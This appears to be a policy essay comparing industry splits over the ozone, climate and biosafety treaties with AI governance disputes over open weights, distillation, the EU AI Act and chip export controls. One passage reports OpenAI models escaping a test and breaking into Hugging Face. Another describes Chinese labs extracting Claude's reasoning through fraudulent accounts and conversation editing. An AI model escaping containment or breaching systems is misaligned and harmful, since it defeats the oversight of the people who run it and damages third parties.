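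The chemical companies that had accepted limits on CFCs fought to protect the substitutes. Some of these substitutes, HCFCs, also damage ozone, though much less than CFCs. DuPont and Atochem were the leading producers, and Falkner credits them with securing largely industry-friendly terms in 1992, when governments set a phase-out date of 2020 with exemptions. A company that supports one rule may therefore oppose the next if the first has given it a new product to defend.

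Compliance was good but not complete. The United States taxed CFCs heavily to make substitutes competitive, and the tax created a black market. At some American ports, CFCs were second only to narcotics in the value of goods smuggled. DeSombre cites industry estimates that up to 20 per cent of the CFCs in use may have been bought illegally, but expects the problem to shrink as old air conditioners wear out.

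### Whether science and the threat of regulation did the work

The change in the companies' position may have been a result of the pressures that produced the treaty rather than a cause of it. Benedick calls science the indispensable element, and DuPont's executives also gave it the credit. Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, said that the company's views had evolved with the best available scientific information. This is a convenient explanation for a company that rivals suspected of using a treaty to sell new products. It also fits 1988 better than 1986, because by Benedick's own account the theory was still unproven during the negotiations, and most scientists considered the Antarctic ozone hole an anomaly that their models could not explain. But the hole frightened people enough to change the politics. In the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, Rowland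 said that the hole "got the governments to believe there is a problem."

The threat of American regulation explains more of the firms' behaviour. DeSombre argues that American companies preferred uniform international rules to stricter domestic ones that would not bind their foreign competitors. Richard Barnett made the same argument on industry's behalf in the *New York Times* in November 1986, writing that industry supported international action but would "resist premature, unilateral action" by the United States (quoted in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*).

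Another view is that substitutes made the treaty possible. Dialogue Earth points out that DuPont applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives immediately before and after governments signed the protocol. Grist (2011), which consulted the ozone scholar Edward Parson, argues that the threat of regulation drove the work on substitutes, not the reverse. The dates support Grist's account, because DuPont had abandoned its research in the early 1980s and resumed it only in 1986. But DuPont already knew which chemicals were promising, and without that knowledge it could hardly have estimated that substitutes would take five years.

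Even so, the threat of regulation can't be the whole explanation. The EPA also threatened new rules in 1980, and the companies organised to fight them. By 1986 the ozone hole had made the threat more credible, and years of flat prices had left DuPont with less to lose. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary. One case cannot prove this, but their conclusion fits the sequence of events.

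Science and the threat of regulation probably explain why governments were negotiating and why American firms accepted a treaty. They also explain Europe's signature better than business conflict does, since the European Community agreed to a 50 per cent cut while its own producers were still resisting. The division among companies better explains the lack of organised opposition in Washington and the speed of the phase-out. After the 1988 findings, DuPont could have insisted, as most user industries did, that the existing treaty was strict enough.

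### The climate treaty: from Rio to Kyoto

The Montreal agreement led American companies to organise against mandatory cuts in carbon emissions. The National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition (GCC) for this purpose in June 1989. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) reports that the coalition grew from 16 organisations to a peak of 79 two years later. Electricity, coal, steel and railway interests made up almost half of the membership on average, and the American Petroleum Institute represented the major oil companies. The coalition argued that the science was uncertain, that cuts would harm the economy and that developing countries had to accept obligations too. It urged the Senate to approve the 1992 climate convention, which had no binding targets.

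Insurers were among the first large companies to take the other side. Munich Re and Swiss Re, which insure other insurance companies, warned in 1992 that climate change could eventually bankrupt their industry. When the convention's members met in Berlin in 1995, the insurance industry openly supported a strong protocol, while a middle group, which included chemical and electronics manufacturers, was willing to discuss terms. The GCC sent 25 people to argue against any mandatory requirements. Governments nevertheless decided to negotiate binding commitments for industrialised countries over the next two years. Falkner thinks the middle group helped, because governments could discuss costs with companies that did not reject the whole idea. He is less impressed by the insurers, whose lobbying was politically naive and inexperienced.

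The fossil fuel industry itself split in October 1996, when BP's American subsidiary left the GCC. In a speech in May 1997, BP's head, John Browne, acknowledged the growing scientific consensus, called for precautionary action and announced a major investment in solar energy. BP cited the science as its reason, but it also had a commercial interest in influencing the rules that European governments were likely to adopt.

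Eighteen months before BP's exit, governments had already decided in Berlin to negotiate binding targets, so the exit cannot explain that decision. The American delegation had also begun to signal that it would accept binding targets, after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific advisory body, found evidence in 1995 of human influence on the climate. At most, BP's exit made it easier for governments to continue negotiating.

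The GCC concentrated on the Senate. It held weekly meetings with members of Congress and helped Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel gather support for a resolution against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that did not commit developing countries to limit their emissions too. The Senate passed it 95–0 in July 1997, two months after Browne's speech. The resolution had no legal force, and some of the senators who voted for it must have favoured action on climate. But ratification needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and every senator who voted had backed conditions that the planned treaty would not meet.

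In Kyoto that December, the American delegation accepted a binding protocol anyway. Industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions to an average of 5.2 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The Americans won the right to trade emissions permits but did not secure targets for developing countries. The process stopped at ratification in the United States, because President Clinton never submitted the protocol to the Senate.

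### Exits that came after the treaty

The best-known departures from the GCC came about two years after Kyoto, so they are not evidence that a divided industry led to that agreement. Dunn lists five in *Fossil fuel coalition is burning out*, all between early December 1999 and mid-March 2000: Ford, DaimlerChrysler, Texaco, General Motors and the electricity company Southern Company. After these exits, the coalition had no carmakers and only two oil producers.

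The treaty may have helped cause the division. Falkner argues that the agreement made limits on carbon seem more likely to companies, even in the United States. Brulle also points to pressure from shareholders and from the campaign group Ozone Action. The GCC's director blamed "a campaign of misinformation by fringe environmental groups", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Businesses take 'greener' stand on global warming*, published after Ford left.

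One GCC official gave Brulle a more mundane reason for the departures. Many American firms lost interest because they thought the Senate would never ratify the treaty. The coalition had already struggled to raise money for an advertising campaign in 1998 because its members believed they had won. If that is right, a company gave up little by leaving two years later. In March 2000 the coalition also reorganised itself as a group of trade associations, so a company that resigned could stay connected to it by paying dues to a member association.

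President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the protocol in March 2001. Talking points for a White House meeting with the GCC that June included the line "POTUS rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you." Officials may have been flattering their guests, but the line suggests that the GCC had access to the administration. Falkner argues that Bush's position did not reflect American business as a whole, whose views had become more varied. Oil and coal companies had a closer relationship with the administration than other companies did.

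The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after countries responsible for 55 per cent of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions had ratified it. Without the United States, its supporters needed Russia to ratify. Russia did so in 2004, and the protocol entered into force the following year. It was binding on the countries that ratified it, but it did not cover the United States, the largest emitter among the industrialised countries.

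### The biosafety treaty: a split along a supply chain

Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol, which regulates international trade in living genetically modified organisms, in January 2000. Talks had collapsed the previous year in Cartagena, Colombia, because the United States and five other crop exporters rejected the draft. Under the protocol, an exporter must obtain the importing country's consent before first shipping an organism, such as a seed, for release into the environment. The importing country may refuse as a precaution even if the scientific evidence is incomplete.

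The companies were divided along the supply chain. European supermarkets refused the food that biotechnology firms and North American exporters wanted to sell, so European governments could support strict rules without upsetting some of their own largest food companies. This probably made the governments' position easier to hold, although the supermarkets were responding to their customers and did not need a treaty to do so.

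The exporters still won an important concession. The protocol requires no advance consent for grain meant for food, animal feed or processing, only documents stating that a shipment "may contain" modified organisms. Negotiators also left out most medicines for people, so pharmaceutical companies had less reason to object. The protocol took effect in 2003, after fifty ratifications. The United States, Canada and Argentina, which exported most of the world's genetically modified crops at the time, did not join.

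### Substitutes, economic weight and the veto

Comparing the final results of these treaties cannot identify a cause, because the treaties differ in too many ways. Comparisons within each case are more informative.

The Montreal Protocol set the same deadlines for electronics manufacturers and refrigerator makers, but the electronics manufacturers eliminated CFCs years earlier. Falkner finds little in the treaty's design to explain the difference. Electronics firms could change their own processes, while refrigerator makers depended on a chemical that DuPont and its competitors were still developing. The availability of a substitute therefore mattered even after governments agreed on a binding rule. In the climate talks, no company could make an offer like DuPont's, because nothing could fully replace fossil fuels in the short or medium term. BP could say that action was necessary and that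 it would invest in solar energy, but not that the world could do without oil in five years.

Economic weight helps mainly when it belongs to companies in the regulated business. Insurers were large and had huge investments, but they could not tell an official whether a power station could run without coal. They also found it hard to move their money out of fossil fuel companies, which limited their structural power. Renewable energy firms had relevant knowledge but were small and poorly organised. DuPont was the world's largest producer of the chemicals that governments wanted to restrict, so its estimate was hard to dismiss.

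The veto's importance is clearest in Europe. In the early 1990s European companies fought a proposed tax on energy and carbon with what *The Economist* called "the most ferocious lobbying ever seen in Brussels". The tax needed the consent of every member government, and it failed. A decade later the same governments ratified Kyoto, although many of their companies had been no keener on binding targets than American ones when the climate talks began. Business opposition was strong in both periods, but in the second the opponents did not control a decisive vote.

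On both ozone and climate, producers were divided mainly between America and Europe, but the sides were reversed. American chemical companies accepted an ozone treaty while European ones resisted, so the US Senate faced little organised opposition from industry. On climate, BP and Royal Dutch/Shell, both based in Europe, were the first big oil companies to soften their position. Most of their American competitors remained opposed and had allies in the Senate, which could keep the United States out of a climate treaty.

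## Closed-model labs against open-weight developers

The ozone negotiators had a great practical advantage because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, in factories that governments could inspect and order to stop. A closed-model lab is about as easy to regulate. Its model runs on computers that the lab or its cloud provider controls, so the lab can record requests, refuse dangerous ones, close accounts and switch the model off. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market over security concerns.

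An open-weight developer could not obey an order like that, because it cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

### Rules that depend on control

An agreement might require developers to test every powerful model before release, obtain a licence for it and withdraw it if it proved dangerous. A closed-model lab could test the model together with the filters that block harmful requests. An open-weight developer would have to assume that some users would remove the safeguards, so its model would need to be safe even after strangers had altered it. It would also be unclear who needed the licence when someone in another country published an altered copy. Withdrawing an open-weight model would be close to impossible once people had downloaded it.

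The two kinds of developer would also pay for compliance differently. A closed-model lab charges for every use, so it can pass the cost of testing on to customers, while an open-weight developer earns nothing from many copies of its model. Open models also limit what closed labs can charge, and if a testing rule kept some open models off the market, closed labs would gain sales. Axios reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, call this regulatory capture, meaning that established companies get rules that protect them from competition.

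Closed labs would still lose revenue when a model is withdrawn, and official reviews delay their launches. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forlini and other reporters that the company had to work "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in late June.

### Who gains when good models are cheap

Chipmakers and cloud providers sell computing power, and they can do well when models cost little. In an invented example, a software company sends 100 million tasks a month to a closed model and pays 2 cents for each. The lab spends 0.4 cents of that on a cloud provider's computers and keeps 1.6 cents. The company then moves 70 million of the tasks to an open model, which it runs on the same provider's computers for 0.5 cents a task. Because these tasks now cost less, it runs three times as many of them.

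| Per month | Closed model only | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 million | 240 million |
| Customer's spending | $2.00 million | $1.65 million |
| Closed lab's income after computing costs | $1.60 million | $0.48 million |
| Cloud provider's revenue | $0.40 million | $1.17 million |

The customer saves money, the lab loses 70 per cent of its income and the cloud provider nearly triples its revenue, part of which it spends on chips. But the provider's gain depends on the extra use. If the open model were so efficient that each task cost 0.2 cents, the provider would lose revenue unless the customer at least doubled the number of tasks it had moved.

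Nvidia has a further reason to favour open models. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its big customers, are developing their own chips to depend on it less. Forlini suggests that companies running open models could eventually become Nvidia's main customers. Nvidia has also committed $26 billion to building its own open models, according to Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026).

### The open-weights letter

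These interests came into conflict in July 2026, after the Chinese developer Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones and cost less. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent weeks warning about these models, and that one OpenAI executive spoke of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese technology. Many American start-ups had built their products on the Chinese models, and nearly 200 of them asked the White House not to restrict access. One founder predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" if it did.

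On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), a letter from 25 companies and organisations. The signatories argue that open models let organisations use a cheap model for a routine job, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power.

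| Main business | Original signatories | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and cloud | Dell, Microsoft, Nvidia | More demand for computing power |
| Developing models | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Freedom to publish weights |
| Products and services that use models | Box, CrowdStrike, IBM, Mariana Minerals, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx | Cheaper models and more choice |
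| Investing in or lobbying for start-ups | American Innovators Network, Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | Lower costs for young companies |
| Hosting, ranking or promoting open technology | Arena, Hugging Face, Linux Foundation, Mozilla | More open models to work with |

Only five of the 25 signatories are mainly model developers. The largest group is companies that use models, and several signatories, including IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia, also publish their own weights. The coalition against restrictions was therefore much broader and much richer than the open-weight developers alone.

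OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not initially sign the letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta supporting open-weight AI. OpenAI signed soon afterwards, while Google was still absent, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026). Google, which also had a cloud business to consider, joined over the weekend. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company had "long benefited from open source" and pointed to its Gemma models, according to Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026).

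Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic but also sells access to open models, had still not signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 30 July. By 3 August, the list of signatories had grown to more than 270 and included Amazon and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, but not Anthropic.

### Amodei's case for testing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post on the company's website on 27 July that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open weights. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about terrorists or hostile governments.

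Amodei asked for three other measures: keeping powerful chips out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. Testers would look for cyber and biological dangers and for signs that a model behaves in ways its developers don't intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He also wrote that "testing would need to be global", so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks it might, because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI.

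All three measures would help Anthropic commercially. It can afford tests that smaller developers might not be able to, it sells the outputs that other companies distil, and chip controls slow its Chinese competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at the time, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* notes that successful open models could reduce their profit margins. Amodei says protection from competition has never been his goal. He had held the same views for years, so he is less likely to have invented them for this dispute, but Anthropic has also sold closed models for years, so his consistency doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

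In August, Sacks attacked the testing proposal as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues of models awaiting approval. He also argued that the rule would handicap the United States because China "will not adopt the same constraints", according to Fortune (2026). The Senate had made a similar complaint about Kyoto. An agreement that bound Chinese developers would meet this objection, but the rule would be hardest to apply to their models because most of China's leading developers publish their weights. When the letter appeared, a separate article in Fortune (2026) noted that Xi Jinping had also begun to make a public case for openness similar to Huang's.

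### Zuckerberg's reply

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, joined the argument on 28 July with an article in the *Wall Street Journal*. He asked whether superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions" or available to everyone, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). In a *Financial Times* interview, he opposed a ban on Chinese models and warned that the leading American labs might capture the regulators, as OODA Loop's *Mark Zuckerberg says US should not ban Chinese AI* reports.

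He gave the full argument on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that if only one person had an AI that was brilliant at breaking into computers, everyone else would be in danger, but if everybody had one, they could all use it to secure their systems. To guard against biological weapons, he would rather control physical materials and speed up the development of treatments than restrict knowledge. He also proposed that labs give the government partly trained versions of new models and lend it engineers, so that officials could repair weaknesses in important systems before the finished models came out. He opposed a fixed review period because even a month's delay might cause the United States to lose its lead.

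Meta has less to lose from cheap models than OpenAI or Anthropic, since it earns most of its money from advertising. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, points out that Meta also wanted to catch up with them after its recent models had fallen short of theirs. Meta's own practice weakened Zuckerberg's argument against concentrating AI in a few hands. When he made it, the company's newest flagship model, Muse Spark, was closed, and Il Foglio notes that Meta had cited security reasons for this.

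### Whether open weights help attackers or defenders

Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree mainly about whether defenders can keep up when attackers get the same tools. Amodei's strongest example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when it goes well. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. That is some reassurance about motives, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if the skill required fell sharply.

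The letter's signatories had fresh evidence on computer security. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test that month and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help because the material looked dangerous, so the company used open models on its own machines. The attack also showed that a developer can lose control of a model whose weights it keeps private.

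But Hugging Face needed a capable model that would do the work, and a closed lab could have met that need by giving verified defenders special access. One defender's success also doesn't show what attackers would do with the same weights. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's cyber abilities were well below those of other leading models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The best open model of July 2026 was therefore a poor guide to how dangerous open weights could become. Amodei sensibly proposes testing each model rather than settling the matter in advance, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is too much for a model that nobody can withdraw after release.

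### The quarrel over distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese labs had conducted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Lawfare reported. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many accounts may have looked like ordinary customers. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable, which Moonshot denied.

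Kratsios called distillation legitimate when developers use it to make smaller, more efficient models, but objected to covert, large-scale campaigns against American companies. The letter's signatories similarly defended distillation as a widely used technique and accepted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying. Amodei agreed with that part of the letter. Zuckerberg went further and defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", which would benefit a company trying to catch up. He also supported existing export controls on chips, so he was not arguing for openness towards China in general.

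The Chinese government has its own interest in distillation because it helps developers make up for a shortage of chips and makes AI cheaper for manufacturers. When American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts called it a standard technique. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). One American official said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. An agreement against theft might be possible, but the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as theft.

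The American government had threatened sanctions, and in September three of its security agencies named six Chinese companies in a public advisory. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the government had still not put any of them on its trade blacklist over distillation. The labs were also protecting themselves; Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes an unnamed person who said that such safeguards had helped to delay GLM-5.5, Zhipu's next big model. If technical defences keep working, closed labs will have less reason to push for an international rule against distillation.

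### How Mistral helped to weaken a European rule

In Europe, a division among AI companies had already helped governments soften a rule. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that the AI Act place binding duties on all foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products. Mistral, a French start-up only a few months old, argued that the law should regulate products instead. It planned to compete by publishing its models' weights and had far less money for compliance than its American rivals. Cédric O, a Mistral adviser and shareholder who was France's digital minister until 2022, lobbied against the stricter rules.

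The French government wanted a national competitor to the American labs, and Germany had a smaller one in Aleph Alpha. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, initially without penalties. The deal reached in December gave them only part of what they wanted. It requires all developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but exempts most open models from other paperwork. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" have to test for serious dangers and report incidents. The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, which very few models had reached at the time.

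In the ozone negotiations, DuPont's change of position helped officials who wanted a treaty. Here the division within industry had the opposite effect, because Mistral gave governments that wanted weaker rules a sympathetic company to defend. The closed labs were not defending the stricter text either. OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, according to documents that *TIME* published in 2023. The most important division was between European and American companies, and openness was partly a way to defend the European ones. In February 2024, Mistral released its strongest model with closed weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft.

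Companies split differently over the voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and no leading Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories that August. Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta also had a commercial reason not to sign, because the code included commitments on copyright and on monitoring models after release, and such monitoring is difficult for a company that publishes weights.

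But Mistral and IBM, which also published weights, signed the code. The Act already applied to every company that sold models in Europe, and signing was a simpler way to comply, so for most signatories it looks like hedging. Google signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. A forecaster who counted the signatures as support for strict regulation would have overestimated that support.

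### How stable the division is

When the July letter appeared, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. Two of the three signed the letter within days. A division that can shrink that fast seems a poor basis for predicting a treaty that may take years to negotiate.

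But neither company had to give up much to sign. The letter does not mention China and takes no position on whether governments should require tests before release. Google and OpenAI already published some open models. Two days before the letter, an OpenAI spokesperson had told Axios that China's progress was "not an argument against openness". OpenAI may also have worried about officials deciding which models companies could offer, as Forlini suggests, which would give it a reason to oppose a ban even on its competitors' products.

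Neither company had to abandon its support for testing either. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a body to test advanced models before release, funded by industry and overseen by the federal government. The reviews would be voluntary at first but could become binding, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. So by August almost all the big American developers opposed a ban on open models, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI still favoured some form of testing. A forecaster who asked only whether developers were for or against open weights would have missed this continued support for testing.

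The closed labs disagreed about testing once legislators wrote it into a bill. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent tests every six months, with public reports, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue companies that broke the rules. A few weeks later, on 21 July, OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. Both companies sell access to closed models, so their business model alone cannot explain the difference. Support for a specific bill with penalties is harder to take back than a signature on an open letter, and it gives a negotiator a better idea of what a company would accept.

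## Chipmakers and cloud providers

AI chips are much harder to copy than model weights. Advanced chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a large training run needs thousands of them. TSMC manufactures most of the leading designs, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and three companies supply nearly all the fast memory the chips need. The CFC industry was about as concentrated when governments regulated it.

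*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms because officials can detect large data centres, count the chips in them and stop suppliers from selling more.

### What inspectors could learn from chips

Governments that agreed to limit AI training would want to check each other's compliance. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and that developers keep records that let an inspector work out which training run produced those weights. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

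Counting chips is the easy part. Suppose a country has registered 100,000 chips and secretly sold 1,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 300 chosen at random, the chance that all 300 are still there is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the inspectors will probably notice. If only 100 chips are missing, the inspectors have a 26 per cent chance of noticing.

A register also covers only the chips whose makers take part. Companies have already sold millions of AI chips without tracking, and Huawei designs its own chips and has them made in Chinese factories. A treaty that tracked only Nvidia's chips would miss part of China's supply and would give Chinese buyers another reason to choose Huawei.

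### How a chip could prove where it is

One method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals travel at most 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the question being sent, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the answer but not speed it up. The method fails if someone extracts the key and keeps it on a computer near the server.

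In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on exported AI chips. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia replied on 5 August with a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, arguing that hidden controls would help hackers. Nvidia also had sales to protect, because the bill had already damaged its reputation with Chinese customers even though it was far from becoming law.

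Reuters reported that by December 2025 Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. The software was a little like DuPont's estimate that CFC substitutes would take five years, because it made it harder to argue that location checks were impossible. But DuPont went further than Nvidia by also supporting a treaty.

The American government tightened its chip export rules in November 2026, but location checks are not compulsory under any of the main changes listed in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Cotton's bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027.

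### What tracking would cost

Engineering may be the smallest part of what location checks cost a chipmaker. A hypothetical chipmaker sells 500,000 chips a year abroad at a profit of $20,000 each. Designing and running the checks costs it $100 million a year. Foreign customers who distrust the checks buy 25,000 fewer chips, which reduces profit by $500 million. Middlemen had also been passing 20,000 chips a year to buyers whom the rules exclude, and the chipmaker loses another $400 million when that trade stops.

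A cloud provider with 100,000 chips abroad spends $5 million on the checks. It has to turn away Chinese customers who rented 10,000 chips at a profit of $5,000 per chip. But it gains customers who need 15,000 chips from some smaller competitors that can no longer get the smuggled chips they relied on.

| Profit, $ million a year | Chipmaker with chips to spare | Chipmaker with a waiting list | Cloud provider |
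|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | −100 | −100 | −5 |
| Customers who distrust the checks | −500 | 0 | 0 |
| Customers whom the rules exclude | −400 | 0 | −50 |
| Customers won from competitors | 0 | 0 | +75 |
| **Net gain** | **−1,000** | **−100** | **+20** |

A chipmaker with a waiting list loses much less because it can sell the same chips to someone else, so chipmakers should mind tracking least during a shortage. But the table covers only one year, and a customer who switches to Huawei may never come back. Nvidia has particular reason to worry about this because programmers around the world write AI software for its chips, which helps keep competitors out.

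### Nvidia and Anthropic on export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and restricted exports of some model weights. Nvidia called the rule "misguided" the same day. Anthropic supported the rule in a post of 30 April 2025, *Securing America's Compute Advantage*, and asked for tighter limits on purchases without a licence and more money for enforcement. Anthropic also described smugglers hiding chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters, accounts that Nvidia dismissed as "tall tales".

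The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that American allies as well as industry had protested against it, so Nvidia's opposition was only part of the pressure.

Nvidia says that export controls push China to develop its own chips and that America is better off if the world builds on American technology. It also had a large business in China to defend, which accounted for about $17 billion, or 13 per cent, of its sales in the year to January 2025. When the American government began to require licences for the H20 chip that April, Nvidia had to write off $4.5 billion.

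Anthropic argues that access to chips will help determine which country leads in AI, a technology with military uses. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from export controls, because they slow its Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers.

The two companies disagree even though they do business with each other. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. By then President Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the proceeds.

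### The GAIN AI Act

Cloud providers took sides when Congress considered who should get priority in buying chips. In October 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under an American arms embargo.

Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill would restrict competition. If the first claim is right, the bill would have taken few chips away from Nvidia's Chinese customers. It would still have added paperwork and delay, and let American customers interfere with sales to others.

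The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Microsoft supported the bill, and that officials at Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff that they did too. Anthropic also backed it. Supporters argued that scarce American chips should go to American companies first, which would benefit Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's biggest customers. Amazon may have had good reason to keep its support private, since it depended on Nvidia for chips. Drahos found the same caution among the oil companies that quietly favoured methane rules.

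On 3 December Jensen Huang met Trump and Republican senators in Washington, and told reporters that the bill was "even more detrimental to the United States than the AI Diffusion Act". A few days later Congress left the measure out of the final defence bill, although the Senate had already passed it once. Nvidia had prevailed over two companies of similar wealth, but the White House reportedly opposed the measure too, so it is hard to tell how much Huang's lobbying affected the outcome.

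But part of the bill's idea survived in the conditions the Commerce Department set for H200 sales to China in January 2026. The department required exporters to certify that American customers would still have enough chips, and it capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States. A forecaster who followed only the bill would have missed these conditions.

### The rule on rented chips

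A location check would not stop a Chinese company from renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip would be where its owner said it was. The Commerce Department addressed this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

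The rule regulates chips rather than the rental of computing power. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The rule applies worldwide and also covers chips that a data centre later switches to serving such customers.

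"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores

*1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800*

and about 760 of them reach the limit. Meta used more than 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, or roughly 21 times as many. The limit therefore leaves room for a Chinese company to run a modest service but not to train a leading model. A provider cannot avoid it by spreading one customer's work across several buildings either, because the rule counts linked data centres together.

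Morrison Foerster describe three other changes:

- Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials see a risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, although the seller has to report the transaction.
- Chip factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted data-centre chip.
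- The government has formally withdrawn most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

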